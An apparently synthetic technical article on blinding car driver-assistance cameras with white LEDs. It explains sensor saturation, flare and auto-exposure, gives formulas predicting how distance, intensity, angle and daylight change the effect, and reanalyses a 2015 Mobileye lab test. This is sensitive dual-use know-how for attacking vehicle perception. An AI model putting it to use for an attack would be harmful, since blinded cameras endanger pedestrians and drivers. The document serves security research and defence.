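# White LED Blinding of Driving Cameras: Mechanism, Experiments and Defences

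## How a driving camera forms an image and how bright light blinds it

White LED blinding means using bright white light from a light-emitting diode (LED) to hide all or part of a scene from a camera. A typical white LED is a blue-emitting chip under a yellow phosphor, which together emit light across the visible spectrum. Driver-assistance and self-driving systems use cameras to read signs, follow lane markings and find other road users. If a camera fails to record a pedestrian, the software that processes its images cannot detect that person.

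Oncoming headlights and a low sun cause some of the same trouble without anyone intending it. Research on deliberately blinding driving cameras goes back at least to 2015, when Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues described shining LED lamps and a laser at a Mobileye C2-270, a camera that warns drivers of hazards, in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*. They distinguished full blinding, which hides the whole scene, from partial blinding, which hides only some of it.

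### From the road to the object detector

The Mobileye unit in that test sat on the windshield, under the rear-view mirror. Light from the road therefore passes through the windshield before reaching the lens, and both affect the image. The lens focuses light from each direction onto a different spot on the image sensor, a silicon chip with a grid of light-sensitive pixels. Silicon also responds to infrared light just beyond the visible range, so many cameras have an infrared-cut filter to remove it.

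A pixel without a filter cannot tell colours apart. *SoK*, a review of security research on car cameras (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), describes the usual solution, which is to cover the pixels with a mosaic of tiny colour filters. In the common Bayer pattern, each block of four pixels has one red filter, one blue and two green. Car sensors often use variants with clear pixels, which admit every colour.

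A readout circuit then turns each pixel's charge into a number, one row at a time in most modern sensors. The image signal processor, which consists of hardware and software, turns these raw numbers into a usable picture. It fills in the missing colours at each pixel, reduces noise, adjusts the tones and usually cuts the number of bits per pixel. The picture then goes to the object detector, a model that finds objects and gives each a confidence score.

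Software (or, in some sensors, the chip itself) measures how bright each picture is and adjusts the exposure time and amplification for the next one. This feedback loop, called auto-exposure, lets one camera work at both noon and midnight, but it also plays a large part in blinding.

### What a pixel can hold

*Advancements in Active-Pixel-Type CMOS Image Sensor Design Techniques and Architectures* (Sim and Jun, 2026) describes the cycle a pixel goes through for every picture. The circuit first clears leftover charge. During the exposure, light frees electrons in the pixel's photodiode, and they build up in proportion to the light. When the exposure ends, the circuit moves the charge to a small capacitor and measures the voltage there.

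A pixel can hold only a limited number of electrons, called its full-well capacity. Once it reaches that limit, it is saturated and reads as maximum white, however much more light arrives. For example, suppose each pixel can hold 10,000 electrons, and that in one exposure a pedestrian's dark coat would produce 300 electrons in one pixel and the asphalt beside the coat would produce 450 in another. If stray light from a lamp adds 12,000 electrons to each, the totals should be 12,300 and 12,450, but both pixels read 10,000. No processing of those two pixels can then separate the coat from the road. Software can at best guess from neighbouring pixels or earlier pictures.

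There is a lower limit too, because the electronics produce a little random signal even in darkness. The ratio between the two limits is the dynamic range. In decibels, as *CMOS Image Sensors in Surveillance System Applications* defines it, the range is

20 × log₁₀ (electrons at saturation ÷ noise electrons in the dark).

If the illustrative pixel has a noise floor of 2 electrons, its range is 10,000 ÷ 2, or 5,000 to 1 (74 dB). That is near the top of the 65–75 dB that Sim and Jun give for conventional sensors taking a single exposure. Every further 20 dB means a tenfold wider range.

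### High dynamic range

Road scenes often need more than 74 dB because the inside of a tunnel and the daylight at its mouth can appear in one picture. High dynamic range (HDR) imaging extends the range in two main ways. The first is to take several exposures in quick succession and merge them, using the short ones for bright areas and the long ones for dark areas. Making the longest exposure ten times the shortest adds 20 dB. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method relies on the light staying steady between exposures, and its test with pulsed light shows how the method can fail. The second way is to change the pixel so that a single exposure covers the range. A split pixel has a large photodiode for dim light and a small one that fills more slowly, while an overflow pixel stores surplus electrons in an extra capacitor. *Super-Exposure Pixels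 Mitigate LED Flicker in the Most Demanding Automotive Environments* (Velichko, 2024) says that merged exposures distort moving objects, and that split pixels cause colour errors and leave less area for dim light. Velichko works for onsemi, which sells overflow pixels, so the criticism of split pixels comes from a competitor.

A Samsung sensor shows what pixel design can add. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *Automotive 2.1 μm Full-Depth Deep Trench Isolation CMOS Image Sensor*, put two photodiodes in each pixel, each holding 10,000 electrons like the illustrative pixel above. The small one is ten times less sensitive, and its overflow goes to a capacitor that holds 210,000 electrons. Ten times less sensitivity and 21 times more storage stretch the upper limit 210-fold, or by 46 dB. Added to 74 dB that makes 120 dB, the figure they report for a single exposure with the chip at 85 °C. (The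 read noise is only 0.83 electrons, but their formula counts all noise, and 120 dB implies a total of about 2.)

Manufacturers now state even higher dynamic ranges. OMNIVISION (2026) gives 140 dB from a single exposure for a sensor meant for parking cameras, and Velichko gives "140 dB and beyond" for onsemi sensors that merge exposures. A range of 140 dB is ten million to one, which is 2,000 times the range of the illustrative pixel.

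Dynamic range figures depend on the sensor's mode. Sony (2025) states a maximum of 150 dB for its IMX828, but 120 dB when the sensor also suppresses LED flicker. Innocent, Velichko and colleagues describe a family of onsemi sensors rated at 150 dB overall and 110 dB in a single flicker-free exposure. LED traffic lights and car lamps often switch on and off many times a second, so a very short exposure can fall in a gap and show the lamp as dark. Avoiding this requires long exposures, which fill pixels at lower light levels.

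Even a sensor with a dynamic range of 140 dB can be blinded. Sony gives the IMX828's saturation level as 47,000 candela per square metre, which it calls the industry's highest. An illustrative lamp that emits 1,000 candela from a face of 10 square centimetres averages a million candela per square metre, about 21 times that level. Detail can also be lost in the image signal processor. Dividing a 140 dB range into ten million equal steps takes 24 bits, but a detector commonly receives 8 bits per colour, so a difference that the sensor recorded can disappear when the processor compresses the tones. The makers' ratings also describe only the chip and don't account for stray light from the lens.

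Some experimental evidence suggests that saturation affects object detection as well as how an image looks. In *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Contreras, Monroy and Bacca (2025) ran the detector YOLOv10 on saturated images, HDR images and images from a modulo sensor, whose pixels start again from zero when they fill up. Detection was about equally accurate on the HDR and modulo images, and clearly worse on the saturated ones.

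### Four ways a lamp hides an object

The most obvious effect is local saturation. The lamp's image fills the pixels it falls on with charge, and they appear as a white patch in the picture. The patch hides objects behind the lamp or close beside it. In CCD sensors, an older type, surplus charge could also spill into neighbouring pixels. The CMOS sensors now usual in cars largely suppress this, according to Sim and Jun, so a patch much larger than the lamp's image is mostly caused by the optics spreading the light.

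Lens flare is that optical part. Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani (2024), in *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles*, start from the ideal case, where a point of light in focus lands on a single pixel. In a real camera some of it bounces or scatters inside the lens and body and lands elsewhere. They describe the result with a glare spread function, which gives the share of a point's light that arrives at each distance from where it belongs:

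g(r) = p₁ δ(r) + p₂ exp(−p₃ r^p₄)

Here r is the distance in pixels. The first term is the light that lands in the right place, the second is stray light that fades with distance, and the four p parameters differ from camera to camera. The image on the sensor is the true scene with every point spread out in this way. For most points the stray light is too faint to notice, but stray light from a lamp thousands of times brighter than the road can be about as bright as the road, and it can reach from one corner of the image to the opposite one.

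Flare takes several forms. *Automatic Flare Spot Artifact Detection and Removal in Photographs* (2021) separates veiling glare, a haze that lowers contrast, from ghosts and halos, which appear as distinct shapes. A ghost can cover an object far from the lamp. In the experiments in *DoubleStar*, a 2021 study of attacks on obstacle avoidance, a ghost appeared as a green orb opposite the lamp across the centre of the picture.

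Veiling glare hides things more gradually. Without the lamp, the pedestrian's coat and the asphalt give 300 and 450 electrons, a difference of 150. Because light arrives at random, each count varies by roughly its square root, here about 20 electrons, so the difference stands out clearly. If the haze adds 6,000 electrons to both, the pixels are still not full and the difference is still 150, but the random variation grows to about 80 and the coat is only 2 per cent darker than the road. A detector can partly compensate by pooling many pixels, so a large nearby object is easier to detect through haze than a small distant one.

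Sources differ on how well the lenses on cars resist flare. Alam and colleagues write that cameras on automated vehicles typically have simple lenses without anti-glare coatings, because of cost and size. *DoubleStar* states that most commercial cameras have anti-reflection coatings, but that a strong white light still produces the green orb. Coatings and hoods do not remove all stray light, as *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) notes for spacecraft cameras. The effect of flare on detection is also not well known. *PaniCar* (2025), a study of emergency-vehicle lights, notes that earlier work mostly scored image quality and seldom checked whether a detector still found its objects.

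Auto-exposure can hide an object far from the lamp by making it too dark. The camera registers a bright picture and shortens the exposure, which dims the lamp in the image but also darkens everything else. Petit and colleagues give the example of headlights at night, where the adjustment can hide signs, road edges and pedestrians in the background. If the exposure falls to a hundredth of its original length, the coat's 300 electrons become 3 and the asphalt's 450 become 4 or 5, against a noise floor of 2 electrons. A hundredfold change is within the normal range of auto-exposure. In the simulations of *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019), the best exposure was 12 milliseconds at one light level and 0.12 milliseconds at another.

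How well automatic exposure control works depends heavily on which part of the picture it measures. In the same simulations, giving most weight to the centre worked about as well for detecting cars, on average, as merging several exposures. But those images typically had a brightness range of only 500 to 1, far less than that of a dark road with a lamp shining into the camera.

Petit and colleagues place the onset of blinding at the point where the camera can no longer darken the image by reducing exposure or gain. Beyond that point, extra light adds to the overexposure and the white area grows. Before that point, a camera can show a small saturated disc in an almost black picture, in which a pedestrian is too dark to see.

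The exposure control also takes time to adjust. It compares a histogram of pixel values with a target, corrects the exposure and repeats this over several pictures. When a lamp comes on suddenly at night, the first pictures still have the long exposure that suited the dark road, and stray light that would be harmless at a shorter exposure can fill pixels across the whole frame. When the lamp goes off, the exposure is too short and the scene stays dark until the control lengthens it. Designers cannot simply speed up the control, because reacting too fast makes the picture's brightness unstable. Petit and colleagues measured these delays and found that they differed widely between light sources. A car at motorway speed travels about 30 metres during each second of delay.

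### White LEDs, infrared LEDs and lasers

Visible light runs from about 400 to 700 nanometres. The infrared LEDs in the 2015 test emitted at 850 and 940 nanometres, so an infrared-cut filter can block them while letting visible light from the scene through. The filter does not stop a white LED, which emits at the same wavelengths the camera uses to image the road. A filter that blocked those wavelengths would also black out the scene. White light also passes through the red, green and blue filters over the pixels, so it can saturate all of them, whereas a red laser acts mainly on red and clear pixels. Infrared lamps can still affect some cameras, because some leave out the infrared-cut filter or move it aside at night to see better in the dark. The Mobileye unit responded to infrared.

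A laser has a narrower beam than either kind of LED. The 650-nanometre laser that Petit and colleagues used made a spot about 1.5 millimetres wide at half a metre, narrower than the camera's 5-millimetre lens, and they concluded that it could affect only one camera at a time. An LED lamp spreads its light over a cone. A lamp with a 10-degree beam lights a circle about 1.7 metres across from 10 metres away, wide enough to cover several cameras on one car, but the light weakens with distance as it spreads.

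The narrow beam also allows a laser to damage a sensor permanently. A lens focuses the nearly parallel laser light into a tiny spot, where it can be a million times more concentrated than at the front of the lens, according to *Visible-Band Nanosecond Pulsed Laser Damage Thresholds of Silicon 2D Imaging Arrays*. *Fresnel Diffraction Model for Laser Dazzling Spots* reports that dazzling a sensor takes several orders of magnitude less light than damaging it. A dazzled sensor recovers.

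An LED emits light in many directions from an extended surface, and a lens can only form an image of that surface, which can't be brighter than the surface itself. As a rough estimate, a very bright white LED (100 million candela per square metre, at 300 lumens per watt of light) seen through an f/2 lens puts about 6.5 watts on each square centimetre of its image on the sensor. *Laser Safety Calculations for Imaging Sensors* gives damage thresholds for continuous exposure that start at about 8,000 watts per square centimetre, more than a thousand times higher. A white LED can therefore saturate a pixel many times over with little risk of burning it.

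## How distance, angle, brightness and lamp size should change the effect

Light from a lamp spreads out as it travels. At twice the distance it covers four times the area, so each square centimetre receives a quarter as much. For a lamp that is small compared with its distance, this gives the inverse-square law:

E = I / d²

E is the illuminance at the camera, in lux, which measures the visible light falling on a surface. I is the lamp's luminous intensity, in candela, which measures the visible light it sends in the camera's direction. The distance d is in metres. A 1,000-candela lamp puts 250 lux on the front of a lens 2 metres away, 10 lux at 10 metres and 2.5 lux at 20 metres.

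Domeke and colleagues extend the law to cover a lamp that points slightly away from the camera or stands higher or lower than it:

E ≈ κ P g(θ) / (d² + h²)

P is the lamp's strength, and g(θ) is the relative brightness of its beam at an angle θ from the centre line. d is now the horizontal distance, h is the height difference, and κ combines all the fixed factors. Height makes little difference in this formula unless the lamp is close. A lamp 4 metres away horizontally and 1.5 metres above the camera is 4.27 metres away in a straight line, so the lens receives 12 per cent less light than it would if the lamp were level with the camera.

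Both formulas describe the light only up to the front of the lens. Saturation happens at the sensor, so predicting it also requires a model of how the lens distributes the light, as *Laser Safety Calculations for Imaging Sensors* points out. The lamp's image and the lens flare change differently with distance.

### The lamp's own image

A lamp of width D at distance d forms an image of width f D / d on the sensor, where f is the focal length of the lens. With a 6-millimetre lens and pixels 3 micrometres wide, the image of a lamp 5 centimetres across is 150 micrometres (50 pixels) wide at 2 metres and 5 pixels wide at 20 metres. Even the 50-pixel disc covers only about a thousandth of a picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, so the image of a lamp this size can't whiten the whole picture by itself.

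Moving the lamp away makes its image smaller but no dimmer. At 20 metres the lens collects a hundredth of the light it collected at 2 metres, and the image has a hundredth of the area, so each pixel inside it receives as much as before. Lecturers at UC Berkeley put the apparent conflict with the inverse-square law to their students as a quiz question. The answer is the camera equation:

E(sensor) = π L / (4 N²)

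L is the luminance of the lamp's face, its brightness per unit area, in candela per square metre. N is the f-number, the focal length divided by the width of the lens opening. The equation has no term for distance, as the University of Arizona's *Radiometry of Lambertian Sources* notes. Greivenkamp's *Radiative Transfer* (2019) adds a correction for close objects, but it is only 0.6 per cent for this lens at 2 metres.

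If the 5-centimetre lamp has an intensity of 1,000 candela, its face has a luminance of about 510,000 candela per square metre. Ignoring losses in the glass, an f/2 lens then puts 100,000 lux on the lamp's image at either distance. The image of a road with a luminance of 1 candela per square metre, about that of a lit street at night, gets 0.2 lux.

Measurements on real lamps support the equation. *Vehicle Motion and Pixel Illumination Modeling* (2015), a study for engineers who want cars to exchange data through their lights, measured the central pixel of an LED's image at different distances and found that its value stayed constant as long as the image covered several pixels. *Simulation and Experimental Validation of Optical Camera Communication* (Narasimman and Alphones, 2025) uses distance to calculate the size of the lamp's image, but not the brightness of its pixels. Its simulation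 predicted fairly well how often a phone and a tablet could read a flashing LED panel from 60 to 200 centimetres away. This is weaker support, because the experiments mainly tested how well the cameras decoded the signal and only spot-checked the brightness.

The rule fails once the lamp is too far away for the camera to resolve. *Optical Camera Communications* (2018), a survey, defines the critical distance as the distance at which an LED's image shrinks to a single pixel. For the lamp and camera above, this is 100 metres. Beyond it, the lamp fills only part of a pixel, and that pixel's brightness falls with the square of the distance. In practice, the change starts at a shorter distance because real images are blurred. *Channel Modeling and LED Spot Detection for Dense Image-Sensor Visible Light Communication* (Shi, Lu and Yamazato, 2026) includes this blur in its model of LED images and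 notes that its width varies with the optics. In the example, a lens focused on the far distance would blur a lamp at 2 metres by about 3 pixels, which hardly matters when the lamp's image is 50 pixels wide.

The effect of a larger lamp depends on whether its intensity or its luminance is held fixed. Doubling the width at a fixed 1,000 candela gives an image with four times the area and a quarter of the luminance, so the total light entering the lens does not change. If luminance is fixed instead, each pixel stays as bright as before but the light entering the lens quadruples. A comparison between a large lamp and a small one is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size unless the experimenters also report intensity or luminance. Domeke and colleagues simulated only a 10-centimetre lamp, so their simulation provides no evidence on size.

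Focal length also complicates comparisons between cameras, because a longer one enlarges the lamp's image along with everything else in the picture. *Laser Safety*, a paper on hazard distances for cameras, therefore defines the extent of dazzle as the fraction of the field of view affected.

### Stray light and the white patch

Flare depends on all the light that enters the lens, so it does weaken with distance. Ritt, Schwarz and Eberle (2020), in *Estimation of Lens Stray Light*, shone lasers into seven commercial camera lenses and measured the light that the glass surfaces scattered. With values close to the ones they measured, their model simplifies to:

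E(stray) = E₀ / (1 + (r / r₀)²)

Here r is the distance on the sensor from the centre of the lamp's image, and r₀ is the distance at which the stray light begins to fade. E₀ is proportional to the light entering the lens, so it follows the inverse-square law with the distance between the lamp and the camera.

Their values give rough estimates for the 6-millimetre lens, though car lenses may scatter more or less light than the lenses they tested. With the 1,000-candela lamp 2 metres away, the stray light 300 pixels from the lamp's image is about 1.1 lux. This is nearly six times the light from the night-time road, and it reduces the contrast between a pedestrian and the road to about a seventh of its value without the lamp. At 20 metres, the stray light is a hundred times weaker and reduces the contrast by only about 5 per cent.

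Close to the lamp in the picture, stray light also determines the width of the white patch. If the exposure lets light from the road fill each pixel to a tenth of its capacity, stray light saturates every pixel where it is at least nine times as strong as the light from the road. In the example, with the lamp 2 metres away, the patch extends about 240 pixels from the lamp's centre and covers about 9 per cent of the picture. At 20 metres, it extends about 24 pixels and covers about 0.09 per cent.

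In this model the width of the patch grows with the square root of the light entering the lens. Stein and Stern (2023), in *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks*, cite early work on infrared cameras that found a cube root instead. (They write "third power", but their formula has the exponent 1/3.) The rules may differ because the light spreads for different reasons. In the model of Ritt and colleagues, scattered light fades with the square of the distance from the patch's centre, but light diffracted at the edge of the lens opening fades with the cube, which would produce a cube root. Ten times as much light would make the patch 3.2 times as wide under the square-root rule and 2.2 times as wide under the cube-root rule. Both rules come from work on lasers, so an LED test could find something in between or a different rule.

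For stray light, making the lamp four times as strong has the same effect as halving its distance. Halving the distance also doubles the width of the lamp's own image, whereas a stronger lamp only adds light to pixels in that image that are already saturated.

These calculations assume a fixed exposure. With auto-exposure, the whole picture can darken as the lamp gets stronger. Cameras also compress brightness when they produce the final picture. In the formula that Narasimman and Alphones use, doubling the light raises a pixel's value by only 37 per cent. Experiments that score average picture brightness may therefore find no steady trend with lamp strength. Domeke and colleagues say automatic exposure and tone mapping probably caused an uneven result of this kind in their camera tests.

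### Aiming angle and field angle

Two angles affect the result. The aiming angle is the angle between the centre line of the lamp's beam and the line from the lamp to the camera. The field angle is the angle between the camera's viewing direction and the line from the camera to the lamp. Turning the lamp in place changes only the aiming angle, and turning the camera in place changes only the field angle.

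The aiming angle works through the beam pattern, which describes how a lamp's intensity varies with direction. The model in *Rate Maximization in Vehicular uRLLC with Optical Camera Communications* (2019) treats vehicle LEDs as generalized Lambertian sources, which in their usual form have the intensity

I(θ) = I₀ cosᵐ θ

where I₀ is the intensity at the centre of the beam. An LED without a lens or reflector has m close to 1, and its intensity falls to half at 60 degrees. Optics that concentrate the beam raise m. If the intensity falls to half at 10 degrees, m is about 45.

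If each lamp emits 1,000 lumens, the bare LED has about 320 candela at the centre of its beam and the concentrated one about 7,400. At 30 degrees off centre, the bare LED still has about 280 candela, while the concentrated one drops to 11. A wide beam therefore needs much less accurate aim, but it delivers far less light to the lens when both are aimed perfectly. Real flashlights do not follow the formula exactly, since many have a bright centre surrounded by a weaker ring of light.

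In a lens without distortion, a lamp at field angle φ appears f tan φ from the centre of the picture. With the camera above, a lamp at 10 degrees appears about 350 pixels from the centre, and one at 20 degrees about 730 pixels. A lamp more than about 26 degrees to the side is outside the picture. For detection, the white patch's position relative to a pedestrian matters more than its distance from the centre.

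A large field angle also dims the lamp's image a little. The University of Arizona's notes give the standard rule that brightness falls with the fourth power of the cosine of the field angle, which means a loss of 22 per cent at 20 degrees. Shi and colleagues describe a further loss, called vignetting, in which the lens barrel blocks part of the light from LEDs near the edge of the view and their images look clipped. Neither loss is likely to prevent saturation, because the example lamp has about 11 times the luminance at which Sony's IMX828 sensor saturates and would still be well above that level at half the brightness.

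How flare changes with field angle is harder to predict because it depends on the shapes, coatings and spacing of the lens elements. A ghost often moves in the opposite direction to the lamp. Light from a lamp just outside the picture can still enter the lens and cause haze. Ritt and colleagues pointed their laser down the centre of each lens, so their measurements do not show how flare changes with angle.

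Moving the lamp or the car usually changes both angles together. For example, if an oncoming car's headlamp passes 3 metres to the side of the camera and both cars point straight along the road, the aiming angle and the field angle are both about 9 degrees when the cars are 20 metres apart and 31 degrees at 5 metres. The shorter distance alone would multiply the light at the lens by 12, but the camera also moves out of the centre of the beam and the headlamp's image moves out of the picture. A drive-past test therefore cannot isolate the effect of distance.

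Published work does not always distinguish between these angles. Domeke and colleagues define their angle as the aiming angle. In *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested flashlights beside the road and used a formula to estimate the lights' influence. The formula uses the angle at the camera between the lamp and a feature of the road, but the upper limit on that angle depends on the flashlight's beam angle. If the flashlight were turned away, much less light would reach the camera, but the estimate would not change.

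### Watts, lumens and candela

Papers and product labels give the strength of a lamp in several units, and often omit the information needed to convert between them. Electrical watts measure the power a lamp draws. Optical watts measure the power it emits as light, which for a white LED might be 40 per cent of the electrical power. Lumens also measure the total light emitted, but weight each wavelength by the sensitivity of the human eye. Candelas measure how much of that weighted light goes in a particular direction.

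A lamp that draws 10 watts and turns 40 per cent of them into light emits 4 optical watts, or 1,200 lumens at 300 lumens per optical watt. Spread evenly over a cone 40 degrees wide, this light has an intensity of about 3,200 candela, compared with about 50,000 candela over a cone 10 degrees wide. Two lamps with the same wattage can therefore differ 16-fold in the light they send to a camera, purely because one has a narrower beam.

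Lou and colleagues report that their flashlight emits 3,000 lumens with a beam angle of 40 degrees. If the light fills that cone evenly, the intensity is about 7,900 candela, which gives about 20 lux at 20 metres. But manufacturers often define the beam angle as the angle at which intensity has dropped to half. Under that definition, the generalized Lambertian formula gives about 5,800 candela.

Watts are more ambiguous, because Domeke and colleagues use them for optical power in their simulation but for the manufacturer's flashlight rating in their camera tests. A 2-watt lamp would emit about 600 lumens in the simulation, but a real one would emit about 240 if its rating refers to electrical power. Narasimman and Alphones call their LED panel's 3,600 candela per square metre its luminous intensity, but that is a unit of luminance.

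A light meter next to the lens avoids most of these conversions. Domeke and colleagues used one to match a steady comparison light to their pulsed lamp. The lux reading still only approximates what the camera receives, because a sensor does not respond to colours exactly as the eye does. It also does not measure the lamp's size or luminance.

### Ambient light

A matt surface with reflectance R under an illuminance E has a luminance of E R / π. A road that reflects 10 per cent of the light has a luminance of 1 candela per square metre under about 31 lux of street lighting and 2,000 under about 63,000 lux of sunlight. To keep the road at the same grey level in both cases, auto-exposure must make the product of exposure time and amplification 2,000 times smaller in daylight.

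The lamp's output has not changed, so its contribution to the picture shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the camera reaches that grey level by adjusting only its exposure time, and the road always gives 1,000 electrons per pixel, out of a capacity of 10,000. With the lamp 2 metres away, stray light adds about 5,800 electrons at night to a pixel 300 pixels from the lamp's image. In sunlight it adds about 3, too few to notice.

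Daylight should affect the lamp's own image much less than the haze. The lamp's face is 510,000 times as bright as the road at night and 255 times as bright in the sun. At the daytime exposure, the lamp would produce about 255,000 electrons per pixel, 25 times what the pixel can hold. Daylight should therefore remove the haze but only shrink the white patch to roughly the size of the lamp. An HDR camera might also recover detail close to the lamp.

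The difference an experiment finds between day and night depends on the light levels the researchers chose. Domeke and colleagues simulated daytime with an overhead source of 500 kilowatts and night with one of 20 kilowatts, a ratio of 25 to 1. In their camera tests they measured ambient light in lux, and they do not treat the two scales as equivalent. A sunlit road is far more than 25 times as bright as a street-lit one, so the effect could change more between night and day on a real road than in the simulation.

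### Predictions for the experiments

Each row of the table assumes that one parameter increases while the others stay the same.

| Parameter | The lamp's own image | Stray light and the surrounding white patch | What could hide the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Area shrinks with the square of distance; brightness per pixel stays the same until the image is only a few pixels wide | Stray light falls with the square of distance; the patch narrows | Both angles change as a car approaches |
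| Luminous intensity | Same size; no visible change once saturated | Stray light rises in proportion; the patch widens more slowly | Auto-exposure darkens the rest of the picture |
| Lamp size, at fixed intensity | Area grows with the square of lamp width; luminance falls | Little change far from the lamp | A larger lamp often has a higher intensity too |
| Aiming angle | Usually dimmer, but may stay saturated | Weakens as the camera leaves the beam, fastest for a narrow beam | Weaker light around the main beam |
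| Field angle | Moves towards the edge and then out of the picture; slightly dimmer | Depends on the lens; ghosts move and haze may remain | Distortion and vignetting in wide-angle lenses |
| Beam width, at fixed lumens | Dimmer, but may stay saturated | Weaker at the centre of the beam and less sensitive to aim | Different definitions of beam angle |
| Ambient light | Often still saturated in daylight | Much weaker relative to the scene; the patch shrinks towards the size of the lamp | Limits on exposure time at night; HDR processing |

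## The 2015 laboratory test of LED lamps on a Mobileye camera

Jonathan Petit, Bas Stottelaar, Michael Feiri and Frank Kargl tested a Mobileye camera in 2015, and their measurements can be compared with these predictions. Petit presented the work at Black Hat Europe, a security conference, together with attacks on a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. According to the talk's abstract, Black Hat's *Self-Driving and Connected Cars* (2015), the results already mattered for ordinary cars because their driver-assistance systems used the same kinds of sensor. Stottelaar's master's thesis at the University of Twente, *Practical cyber-attacks on autonomous vehicles* (2015), more cautiously described the experiments as laboratory proofs of concept.

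### The camera and the assumed attacker

According to Mobileye's *C2-270 Collision Prevention System User Manual*, the C2-270 alerts the driver to an imminent collision with a vehicle or pedestrian, following too closely and drifting out of a lane. It also controls the high beams by checking for oncoming vehicles up to 800 metres away, so its camera routinely films bright lamps in the dark. None of these functions steers or brakes the car.

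In the talk's slides, *Self-Driving and Connected Cars*, Petit (2015) identified the image sensor as an Aptina MT9V024, which has 752 by 480 red and clear pixels and takes 60 pictures a second. Its dynamic range is more than 55 dB in ordinary mode and more than 100 dB in HDR mode, according to onsemi's datasheet, *1/3-Inch Wide VGA CMOS Digital Image Sensor* (2018). The ordinary figure is a ratio of only about 560 to 1, well below the 65–75 dB of today's conventional sensors. The makers also enhanced the sensor's response to near-infrared light, which helps explain why infrared lamps affected it.

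Petit and colleagues assumed an attacker with little time or money, who uses ordinary parts costing less than 60 dollars and leaves no damage. This attacker knows what the camera is for but not how it works. The light might come from another vehicle, from the roadside, or from equipment fitted to a car by someone with brief access to it. The measurements did not reproduce any of these situations, because both the camera and the lamp were stationary in a laboratory.

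### The checkerboard test

In the main experiment the camera faced a checkerboard, and the researchers placed a light source 50, 100, 150 or 200 centimetres in front of the camera. They worked in a dark room (0 lux) and a lit one (250 lux). The sources were a white LED, an ultraviolet LED (365 nanometres), an infrared LED (850 nanometres), a square of 25 infrared LEDs (940 nanometres) and a red laser. They ran each LED source at half power and at full power.

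To score a result, they compared the picture's tonal distribution with the lamp off and on. A tonal distribution is a histogram that counts the pixels at each of 256 grey levels, from black to white. The score is the correlation between the two histograms, so 1 means that they have the same shape and values near 0 mean that they have little in common. Lower scores therefore mean more disturbance. Petit and colleagues did not print a formula, but some of their scores are negative, which fits the standard correlation coefficient:

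r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²]

Here aᵢ is the number of pixels at grey level i with the lamp off, bᵢ is the number with the lamp on, and ā and b̄ are their averages over all 256 levels.

The formula ignores where the pixels are, so shuffling all the pixels in a picture would still give a score of exactly 1. The score can also drop sharply after changes that hide nothing. For example, suppose a checkerboard picture has half its pixels at grey level 60 and half at 180. If the camera brightens everything by one level, the two histograms no longer overlap and the score falls to −0.008, although nobody could see the difference.

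The score can also indicate almost no disturbance when part of the picture is completely hidden. If a white patch covers a fifth of that same picture and leaves the rest unchanged, the score is 0.94. If the picture's pixels are instead spread evenly over 100 grey levels, the same patch gives 0.25. A real checkerboard picture lies between these two cases because of noise and uneven lighting. Scores from different backgrounds or room lighting are therefore hard to compare, and no particular score marks the point at which a camera is blind.

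### What the white LED did

At full power in the dark room, the white LED scored 0.109 at 50 centimetres, 0.118 at 100, 0.230 at 150 and 0.323 at 200. In the lit room, the scores at the same distances were 0.400, 0.777, 0.941 and 0.927. The disturbance weakened with distance and was much smaller with the room lights on, as would be expected from the optics.

The half-power results allow a stricter check. If half power means half the light, the inverse-square law gives the relative amount of light reaching the lens for all eight combinations of power and distance. The table sorts the combinations by that amount, with full power at 1 metre set to 1.

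| Power and distance | Relative light at the lens | Score in the dark room | Score in the lit room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 50 cm | 4 | 0.109 | 0.400 |
| Half, 50 cm | 2 | 0.098 | 0.492 |
| Full, 100 cm | 1 | 0.118 | 0.777 |
| Half, 100 cm | 0.5 | 0.120 | 0.901 |
| Full, 150 cm | 0.44 | 0.230 | 0.941 |
| Full, 200 cm | 0.25 | 0.323 | 0.927 |
| Half, 150 cm | 0.22 | 0.280 | 0.946 |
| Half, 200 cm | 0.13 | 0.748 | 0.924 |

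The scores in both columns rise fairly smoothly as the light decreases, with a few small reversals. So for this lamp, the amount of light entering the lens predicts the score well, whether the light was changed by distance or by power. In the dark room, the score hardly changes until the light has fallen to about half its value at 1 metre, then climbs. In the lit room, it climbs from the start and levels off above 0.9. The score passes 0.5 at roughly ten times as much light in the lit room as in the dark one.

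That factor of ten is only a rough guide, because the score measures different things in the two rooms. At 0 lux the checkerboard reflects no light, so with the lamp off the camera records a black picture, perhaps with some amplified noise, and the checkerboard is already invisible. A low score in the dark room means that the picture stopped being black, and light from the lamp bouncing off the walls could contribute to that by making the checkerboard more visible. On a road at night, by contrast, headlights and street lamps light the things a camera needs to see.

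The lit room is the better test of blinding. Petit's slides summarise the white LED's effect there at 50 centimetres as "Affect background", so the change was not confined to the lamp's own image. From 1.5 metres outwards, the scores stay between 0.92 and 0.95. A score of 0.94 is compatible with a large white patch, as the checkerboard example shows, but also with a tiny one plus a slight change in exposure, so these scores don't establish that the effect was negligible.

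The study gives one score per condition and no error range, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. It also describes the lamp only as a "White LED spot", without giving its wattage, intensity, beam width or size. Readers therefore cannot convert the distances into lux at the lens or work out how a car headlamp or flashlight would have scored.

### The "exponential" error

Petit and colleagues wrote that, under the inverse-square law, the number of light sources needed to deliver the same power "grows exponentially with the distance". This is wrong. Under that law the number grows with the square of the distance:

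N = N₀ (d / d₀)²

If one lamp is enough at 0.5 metres, the inverse-square law means that matching its light takes 4 lamps at 1 metre, 9 at 1.5 metres and 16 at 2 metres. Exponential growth would multiply the number by the same factor for every additional half metre, so the same first step from 1 lamp to 4 would lead to 16 lamps at 1.5 metres and 64 at 2 metres. At 10 metres, the inverse-square law gives 400 lamps and exponential growth about 275 billion.

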